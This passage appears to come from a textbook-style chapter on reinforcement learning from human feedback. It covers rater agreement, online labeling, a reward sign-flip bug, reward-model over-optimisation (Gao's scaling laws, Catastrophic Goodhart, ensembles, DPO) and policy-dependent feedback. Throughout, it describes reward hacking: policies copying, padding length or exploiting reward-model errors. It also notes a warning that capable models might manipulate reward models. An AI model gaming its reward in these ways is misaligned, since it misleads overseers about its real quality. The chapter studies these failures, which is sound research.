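During data collection, 5% of the questions each went to five different raters. The researchers later labeled 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, to measure how often raters agreed with one another and with the researchers. When choosing among four texts, two raters picked the same one 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. Two researchers agreed about 61% of the time on both tasks.

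On summaries, a rater and an author agreed 38% of the time, less often than two raters did. This could happen if raters shared a shortcut that authors did not use. The evidence is only a hint, because the margin of error on the author figures is five percentage points and the summaries being compared all came from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied.

Raters sometimes disagreed even when they weren't rushing, because the instructions gave no rule for weighing different faults against each other. For example, one summary may be accurate but miss the point of the post, while another gets the point but repeats itself. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a problem with a summary, or to correct it, because two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept each other's complaints.

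An earlier version of the project asked raters to score summaries from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training because raters adjusted to the summaries they were seeing. A summary that earned an 8 when most others were bad might earn a 6 once the model had improved. Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater who becomes stricter about every summary will still choose the same one out of four. Comparisons do not help if raters change their minds about what makes a summary good, and other studies have looked for that kind of drift.

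The scores had also made poor raters harder to detect. Even good raters used the scale differently, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, a poor rater could pass the checks with a simple strategy.

### Half an hour to check a label

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training because, as the Pong agents had shown, labels on an early policy are of little use for predicting what a later one will do. Training paused whenever labeling fell behind schedule. Three quarters of the labels due during training had to be in by the halfway point. The software retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during training.

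For this to work, Scale had to return labels about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text, which weakened its method of catching bad raters. Scale had a few trusted raters label a large set of examples and kept the ones they agreed on as test questions. It mixed these into the real work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. All the test questions used text from the original GPT-2. At the start of training, nobody could tell them from real questions, but they looked different later because the model being trained had begun to copy. A rater could then, in principle, answer the tests carefully and rush through everything else. The tests also contained little of the wholesale copying that raters by then had to judge.

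Labels went into training so quickly that mistakes were hard to undo. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model, and the policy might have trained on the reward model's scores. The researchers often noticed a drop in label quality only after the run had ended. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training could break all three, so the researchers sometimes had to turn off online collection to find it.

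Online collection seemed to produce better summaries. In 64% of comparisons on Reddit and 65% on news, raters preferred the online model to one trained on the same number of labels for the original GPT-2's outputs. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The offline Reddit model often wrote inaccurate summaries. But results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons, which is hard to explain except by chance. Online collection made no difference on the style tasks.

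The team had also collected the offline labels under the same 30-minute time pressure, because it had expected to need online collection for everything. The experiment therefore compared online labels with offline ones, and could not show what slower, more careful labeling might have achieved.

### A sign error overnight

During one run on the sentiment task, the researchers wanted cheerful text and had told raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. A bug introduced by a code change then reversed the sign of the reward.

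A sign error like this would normally have been easy to spot. Training maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, and reversing that whole quantity turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from GPT-2, which produces gibberish. Similarly, when Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a separate test, the model wrote strings like "easily easily easily", which a sentiment classifier scored as 99.97% positive. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty was reversed twice and worked as intended. The policy stayed close to natural English while it searched for the text that raters would like least.

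With its reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. A Pong agent with a reversed score would merely avoid the ball. More careful raters would have made the problem worse, because the more consistently they rejected explicit text, the more clearly the reversed reward would have favored it. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a rater who saw something badly wrong could halt training.

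### Slower labels and better-trained raters

Ziegler and colleagues thought that data quality had limited their results and that online collection had made it worse. They proposed working in batches. Researchers would collect labels on the current model's text, train a reward model on them, freeze it, train the policy against it, and then collect a new batch from the improved policy. They could take as long as they needed to check each batch. Retraining the reward model on all the labels for each batch takes little compute because people produce so few of them.

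Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan for Reddit posts. They avoided training on news because copying the opening of an article already worked so well as a summary. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry.

New raters labeled examples in paid training and sometimes got immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In the main task, Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, in order to expose ambiguous wording. This step probably also made the copying shortcut less tempting, since raters could not yet search the post for matching sentences.

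Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they differed. The researchers labeled some comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest raters.

On a set of summaries from a single model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable to those from 2019, because the choice was now between two summaries, where guessing gives 50% agreement. It is fairer to compare the two kinds of agreement within each study. In 2019, raters agreed with researchers on Reddit summaries much less often than researchers agreed with each other, and by 2020 that gap had closed.

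Although Stiennon and colleagues screened their raters carefully, the reward model did not improve when they left out the labels of raters who agreed with them less often. Other attempts to filter the data generally made it less accurate. Once raters understood the task, even their less reliable labels were worth keeping. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to pay for labels on three different comparisons.

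The team also watched for *rater drift*, a gradual change in the standard that raters apply. Most batches included comparisons between the human-written summaries and those of a fixed model. If raters began to favour one side more, their standards had probably changed. The preference stayed roughly constant throughout the project.

### What the repair achieved

Stiennon and colleagues used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the top score to 45% of the larger preference-trained model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, though their preference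 training had used only Reddit posts.

The 2020 summaries no longer relied on copying. The team measured copying by finding the longest sequence of word pairs that each summary shared with its post, in the same order. This sequence accounted for 46% of the word pairs in the larger model's summaries, slightly less than the 49% for the same model before preference training. In 2019, preference training had raised whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 4% to 71%.

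Better raters may not fully explain this. The 2020 models learned from human-written summaries before preference training, and the 2019 model that had done the same copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit. The change in what raters rewarded is clearer. In 2019 they preferred the pure copier to that model 80% of the time. The new project also used bigger models and cleaner data, so its results cannot show how much batches or rater training each contributed.

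A milder version of the problem remained. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries moved toward the maximum length allowed. Controlling for length reduced the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. The reward model exaggerated the raters' preference for length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

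*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a forum discussion with the same title as OpenAI's post, raises a further objection. The people who judged the final models seem to have been the same people who supplied the training labels, so they would be expected to like a model fitted to their tastes. Ziegler and colleagues had faced the same problem, but by 2020 there was a partial answer. In the main evaluation, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another, so the tastes the model may have been fitted to were close to the researchers' own.

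### A reward that stands still between batches

All this took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Training the larger model by reinforcement learning also took the equivalent of about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data still means training in rounds and spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

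The repair also brought back the frozen reward model that had failed in the Atari tests. In the 2019 system, new labels corrected the reward model every 100,000 episodes on average. In 2020, the policy trained for a million episodes against one version. If the policy found a kind of summary that the reward model overrated, raters could not correct the error until the next batch. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, adds that errors are likely at the high end of the reward scale, because the first labels cover the starting model's text, most of which is not very good.

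Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive reward models, as their dataset grew from about 11,000 labels to about 65,000. Roughly 12,000 of the final labels involved summaries from policies trained against the third model, so raters eventually saw what those policies had learned to write. Between rounds of labeling, the KL penalty limited how far policies could exploit the reward model's errors. When the researchers weakened the penalty enough in a test, raters disliked the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

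*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF, using a more trusted reward model in place of human raters. The gap between predicted and true quality shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never closed. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the safest approach, though it gave the policy less room to improve.

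## Measuring the over-optimisation of reward models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed that a reward model can become misleading when a summariser is optimised too heavily against it. They trained a series of summarisers against the third of their four reward models, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Under a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains, but raters liked the summaries less. Under the weakest penalties, the summaries the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

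*Over-optimisation* is training against a reward model past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the model's score keeps rising. This had already happened to Atari agents trained on frozen reward models. Hand-written measures can be over-optimised too. When Stiennon's team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they chose with a reward model. As the models improved, ROUGE's agreement with raters also fell, from about 57% on summaries from models trained only to imitate people to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the preference-trained model.

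### Why an accurate reward model can still fail

The reward models in that project predicted raters' choices well. The final 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with raters on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). But that accuracy is an average over the test set, and a policy's outputs move away from the test set during training, as the Pong agents' play did. Training makes whatever the reward model overrates more common, including faults too rare in the labels to affect its accuracy.

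Over-optimisation comes partly from selection alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the reward model's score equals true quality plus random noise. Picking a high-scoring answer then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to the variance of each. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points above average in true quality.

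Noise of this kind makes the reward model's scores too high, but a higher score would still mean a somewhat better answer. Gao and colleagues explain an actual decline in quality by the policy's drift away from the answers that raters labeled. In their example, if longer answers were always better among the labeled ones, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

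### A large model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the decline precisely, but this required far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the judge. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured the gold score, which served the same purpose as the hidden game score in the Atari studies.

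The experiments used two optimisation methods: reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with no KL penalty, and *best-of-n sampling*, which doesn't train the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods move the output away from what the starting model would usually write, and the KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm and measured in nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats.

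They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that a simple curve fitted each method:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast optimisation pays off at first and β how fast the damage grows. Both depend on the reward model. Here is the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

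| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2. By d = 4 the gain is gone, and the answer that outscored 24 million others on the proxy is no better than the first one the model wrote. With other coefficients, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

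The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Its formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning also covers much more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of improvement or damage, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than KL distance, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

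The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

### Bigger reward models, more labels, bigger policies

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores when the policy and the number of labels stayed the same. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit reward models of every size, and the benefit of size came entirely from a smaller β. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a steady gain in robustness to unfamiliar answers.

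More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above it, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same labels made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many labels raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This was surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still relies on it when reviewing how over-optimisation varies with policy size. It also cites work outside language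 models in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, earning higher proxy reward and lower true reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curves might break down for models that could.

### What happens with real labels

The experiment's main limitation is that no human took part. The gold model's choices were correct by definition, so the curves show only the damage caused when a proxy doesn't match the gold model. People also make mistakes that a policy can exploit, which would add to the damage.

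In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested over-optimisation under more realistic conditions. They split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave clearly higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation.

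This test probably understates the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that both reward models were built from language models trained on the same text, so they were likely to share mistakes, and a shared mistake does not show up as a gap between them. People judged the outputs in the 2020 summarisation work and in the AlpacaFarm study, where answers from models trained on human labels improved and then got worse. The rise and fall is therefore well established, but the specific distances and thresholds come from models that are very small by current standards.

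### What a KL penalty can do

If quality rises and then falls during training, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. The gold score settled sooner with the penalty, but at any given distance from the starting model it was the same as without it. The penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between predicted and true quality. The researchers cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

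Stopping early requires knowing where the peak is, which the reward model's own score can't show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the final system on human judgments kept out of training, along with safety tests and prompts designed to cause failures.

How well the penalty works also depends on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is *light-tailed*, the chance of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows. If it is *heavy-tailed*, the chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are rare but still common enough that the penalty can fail.

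Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². Then one answer in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. If a policy produced such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaved exactly like the starting model, its average reward would rise by at least one point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. If it instead produced answers overrated by more than a million points, once in a million times, the reward would rise by as much with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. With even larger and rarer errors, the policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence, while hardly any of its answers change.

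Light-tailed errors prevent this. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, using a 1,000-point error once in a thousand answers adds about 1 nat of KL divergence, and using larger errors doesn't reduce that. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that heavy-tailed errors allow policies with unlimited reward, almost no KL divergence and no improvement over the starting model. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the KL penalty leads to better and better answers, provided that quality has no upper limit.

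The theorem shows only that such bad policies exist, and training may never find them. To see whether real reward models were at risk, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores from the larger model. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point, but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

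The catastrophic case is therefore a warning about future sources of reward and doesn't explain the curves Gao and colleagues measured. The reassuring half of the theorem doesn't fully apply either, because reward errors probably depend on quality. An error that grows with answer length, for instance, isn't just random noise added to the score. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training works as well as it does.

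### Averaging several reward models

Another fix is to use several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with simulated labels and found that it helped. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, who used human preference data for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic.

In one study, researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The preference labels had determined how the reward models judged typical answers, but much less about how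 they judged the top-scoring ones. The disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of the reward models.

Averaging the scores of several reward models did help. When a single reward model chose the best of several Reddit summaries, a larger reward model trained on the same human labels preferred that choice to the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with five from different runs. However, a general-purpose language model that had never seen those labels detected more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. An automatic judge trained on the same data as the reward model can therefore overrate a policy.

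The ensembles could not remove errors that all their members shared. On a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes favourably. The models had all learned to treat these features as signs of quality, from data that contained no such extreme examples, and they extrapolated in the same direction. Their scores therefore lacked the disagreement that an ensemble needs to signal uncertainty.

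A newer experiment gave the same result with language models as the judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using rewards from several evaluator models. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could track the model's real accuracy. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found ways to write solutions that all the evaluators overrated.

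### Why DPO over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell. The most loosely constrained runs usually performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

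Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, which is surprising because the method that produced them uses no reinforcement learning. A simple parabola in d fitted about equally well, though, so the result supports a rise and then a fall in win rate as d grows more than it supports the exact formula. The largest models over-optimised less. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in each pair instead of continually widening it.

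This happens because DPO adjusts the probabilities of the two answers in each pair relative to each other, so the labels don't constrain the probability of answers that nobody compared. Suppose a starting model gives equal probability to three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and no one saw C. A policy that gives A and B 50% each fits these labels as well as possible, but so does one that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that training moved probability to sequences outside the data and made even the preferred sequence less likely.

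A flaw in a separate reward model affects the policy only if the policy encounters it during training. In DPO, the policy itself defines the implied reward, so any shift in probability toward unseen answers changes the policy directly. The usual training statistics give little warning of this. The accuracy with which DPO's implied reward predicted raters' choices was almost unrelated to the quality of the model's summaries.

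### The pull toward length

Length is the most familiar feature that training exaggerates, and increasing it is about the easiest change a policy can make. Training exaggerated length in the 2020 summaries. In the Google experiments, Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the ones raters preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

Rafailov and colleagues found that models relied on length much more when they were small or trained under a tight KL constraint. They hypothesise that a tighter constraint can push a policy toward the simplest feature available.

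One remedy is to penalise length during training. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with DPO, and the models won more often in comparisons that adjusted for length. But the curve still rose and fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. ODIN also targets length, by training the reward model to score length and content separately so that developers can discard the length score. Both methods help only with a bias that someone has already noticed, and neither would have corrected the lists and missing numbers in the Google experiments.

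### Fresh labels on current answers

Penalties and ensembles use existing labels. The alternative is to collect new ones by having people judge the current policy's output. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week and had raters talk to each new policy. The raters preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed dataset. The new conversations also supplied more high-quality answers, which had been scarce in the earlier data. Because repeated rounds usually add labels too, the team also ran a comparison with dataset size held constant.

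Gao's formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from retraining the reward model. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its gold score is βd log k higher than if it covered the same distance in one round. Four rounds add about 1.4βd, and sixteen add twice that. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. It also suggests that new rounds don't reduce the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise in the scores.

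*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulated several rounds of RLHF in 2025 and found diminishing returns but still large benefits. At KL distances above about 200 nats, gold scores were below zero for policies from the first round but stayed positive for those from the fourth. Pooling the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest batch or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little when they had 70 million parameters, but worked almost as well as pooling when they had 160 million.

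Policies that started from the previous round's final policy often failed to recover from over-optimisation, even though their reward model had improved. Fresh labels therefore work best when they are added before the policy has over-optimised much. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

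### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

There are now many variants of these repairs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists estimating the reward model's uncertainty, targeted retraining, and merging the weights of several models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues for combining weaker optimisation with a reshaped reward, because weaker optimisation does not make an unreliable reward reliable, and a reshaped reward still fails if optimisation is too aggressive. Developers still have to decide how far a policy can safely move with the labels they have.

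Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the clearest answer so far. They consider answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so no method can expect to do better than picking the best of those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number, roughly as the square root of the logarithm. The KL limit imposes a ceiling of its own in the same way, since K nats allow a choice among roughly e^K answers. The largest possible gain is therefore about

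σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log 2M)

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality. Even if every labeled answer were relevant to the prompt at hand, 600 comparisons could support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons at most 5.2. The formula also says how to set the limit. K should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more nats. A tighter limit wastes information in the labels, and a looser one invites over-optimisation.

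To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with newer and larger models. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. In the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer in the larger proxies. The slow growth is thus much more certain than its exact form, and it persisted even when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

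A law of this kind, under which more labels seem to bring little benefit for their cost, applies to labels on answers from one fixed model, with pairs chosen before anyone knew which answers would matter. Weekly relabeling is different because each new batch covers the answers that the latest policy has learned to write. Aouad and colleagues leave weekly relabeling to later work. They also used no human labels and trained no policy; they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

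## The virtual dog experiment and raters whose standards change

Weekly relabeling keeps a reward model up to date with what the policy writes, but it relies on raters judging this week's answers by the same standard as last week's. People's judgments are less stable than the scoring in Pong, where a point is worth the same in every episode. One reason, shown in a 2017 experiment with a virtual dog, is that the feedback people give for an action depends partly on how the learner has been behaving. This is called *policy-dependent feedback*.

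### Training a virtual dog

For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green squares. After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock, through "do nothing", to praise and treats. The researchers recorded the setting as a number from −50 to 50.

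Participants were told beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of its behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dogs could not learn, because each followed a script. For two episodes each dog repeated its usual behaviour, and in the third every dog took the alright dog's detour around the green squares. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third episode, when all participants saw the same move from the same square.

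Participants who had been watching a bad dog gave that step an average score of +9.8. Those with a passable dog gave it −18.3, and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. The bad dog's group differed significantly from each of the others, but the difference between the passable and good groups could easily be due to chance. Scores varied widely within every group.

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but the trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness is a poor explanation for the virtual dog results, since all three groups had watched two episodes before they judged the step.

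### Feedback as an advantage

A game's reward function would have returned the same number for that step in all three groups. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback is closer to an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total to expect if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the passable route 6 and the best route 10. The same passable step then has a different advantage for each dog:

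| The dog's usual behaviour | Value of its usual route | Advantage of the passable step | Mean feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Passable | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The feedback and the advantage had the same sign for the bad dog and the good dog, but not for the passable dog. Its behavior hadn't changed, so its advantage was zero, yet participants clearly marked it down. They may have expected some improvement after two rounds of feedback, or compared its route with the shortest one. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

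The idea explains several habits of animal trainers. They stop praising an action once the animal does it reliably, just as an action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it. They react more strongly to large improvements than to small ones. They also reward a mediocre action early in training and discourage it later, which would make no sense if the feedback were a fixed reward.

### An algorithm that expects a changing trainer

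Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have two parts, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead. When the agent takes action a in situation s and the trainer responds with feedback f, the policy's parameters change by

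α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where α is the learning rate, π(s,a) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the fact that common actions receive feedback more often than rare ones. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can't see the policy's probabilities, though, and has to guess them by watching the agent.

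The older algorithm TAMER treats feedback as samples of a fixed reward. It learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can go wrong using a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying by the ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove off. TAMER was predicting a large reward for staying, so one small reward lowered its estimate below the value of driving forward.

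COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback strengthens the action. Using COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including two it failed to learn using TAMER. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used techniques that suited COACH.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended the method to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Their version stores and reuses past experience, as DQN does, but the stored feedback was given on an earlier policy. They therefore weight each stored action by the probability the current policy gives it, divided by the probability the old policy gave it. The weight corrects for the change in how often the agent takes that action, but it does not change the feedback. Praise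 for a passable action still counts as praise after the agent has learned a better one, until newer experience replaces it in the store.

### What this implies for preference labels

Chatbot training mostly uses comparisons, for which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different baseline. In the Atari studies, the reward model assumed that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. In one clip it walks two steps toward the goal, and in another it walks two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater judging by total reward would have no preference. Most people would prefer the first clip, because walking two steps away adds four steps to the agent's trip.

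Knox and colleagues call this loss *regret*, which is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Regret would also explain why raters in Enduro gave the agent credit for getting closer to the next car. A reward model fitted to choices based on regret learns the *optimal* advantage, which compares each action with the best possible policy. Unlike the baseline in COACH, this one stays the same as the learner improves.

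Knox and colleagues prove that if the model learned the optimal advantage perfectly, using it as a reward would not change which policies are best. The reward would also be unusually easy to learn from, because it marks every wrong step immediately. But a model trained on a limited number of labels makes errors. Its scores also have no natural zero, so they may all be too high or too low by the same constant. If that constant makes a loop of actions worth more than zero in total, an agent that adds up its rewards will repeat the loop forever, like the boat in CoastRunners. If every loop is worth less than zero, the agent will end the episode as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues confirmed this pattern in small grid worlds, using labels that a program generated from regret.

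They then apply the argument to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer and ignore the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify, because a good answer now might lead to a worse conversation later. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The training procedure is the same under either interpretation, but the interpretation would matter if developers began adding up scores over several turns. The grid-world results suggest that a chatbot could then gain from prolonging a conversation or cutting it short.

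This plausibly explains why a seemingly crude method works so well, but Knox and colleagues did not test the explanation on a language model. It also requires raters to have some idea of how the best possible assistant would continue the conversation, which is a lot to expect. And it can't explain the dog experiment, where the optimal advantage of the passable step was the same for all three groups.

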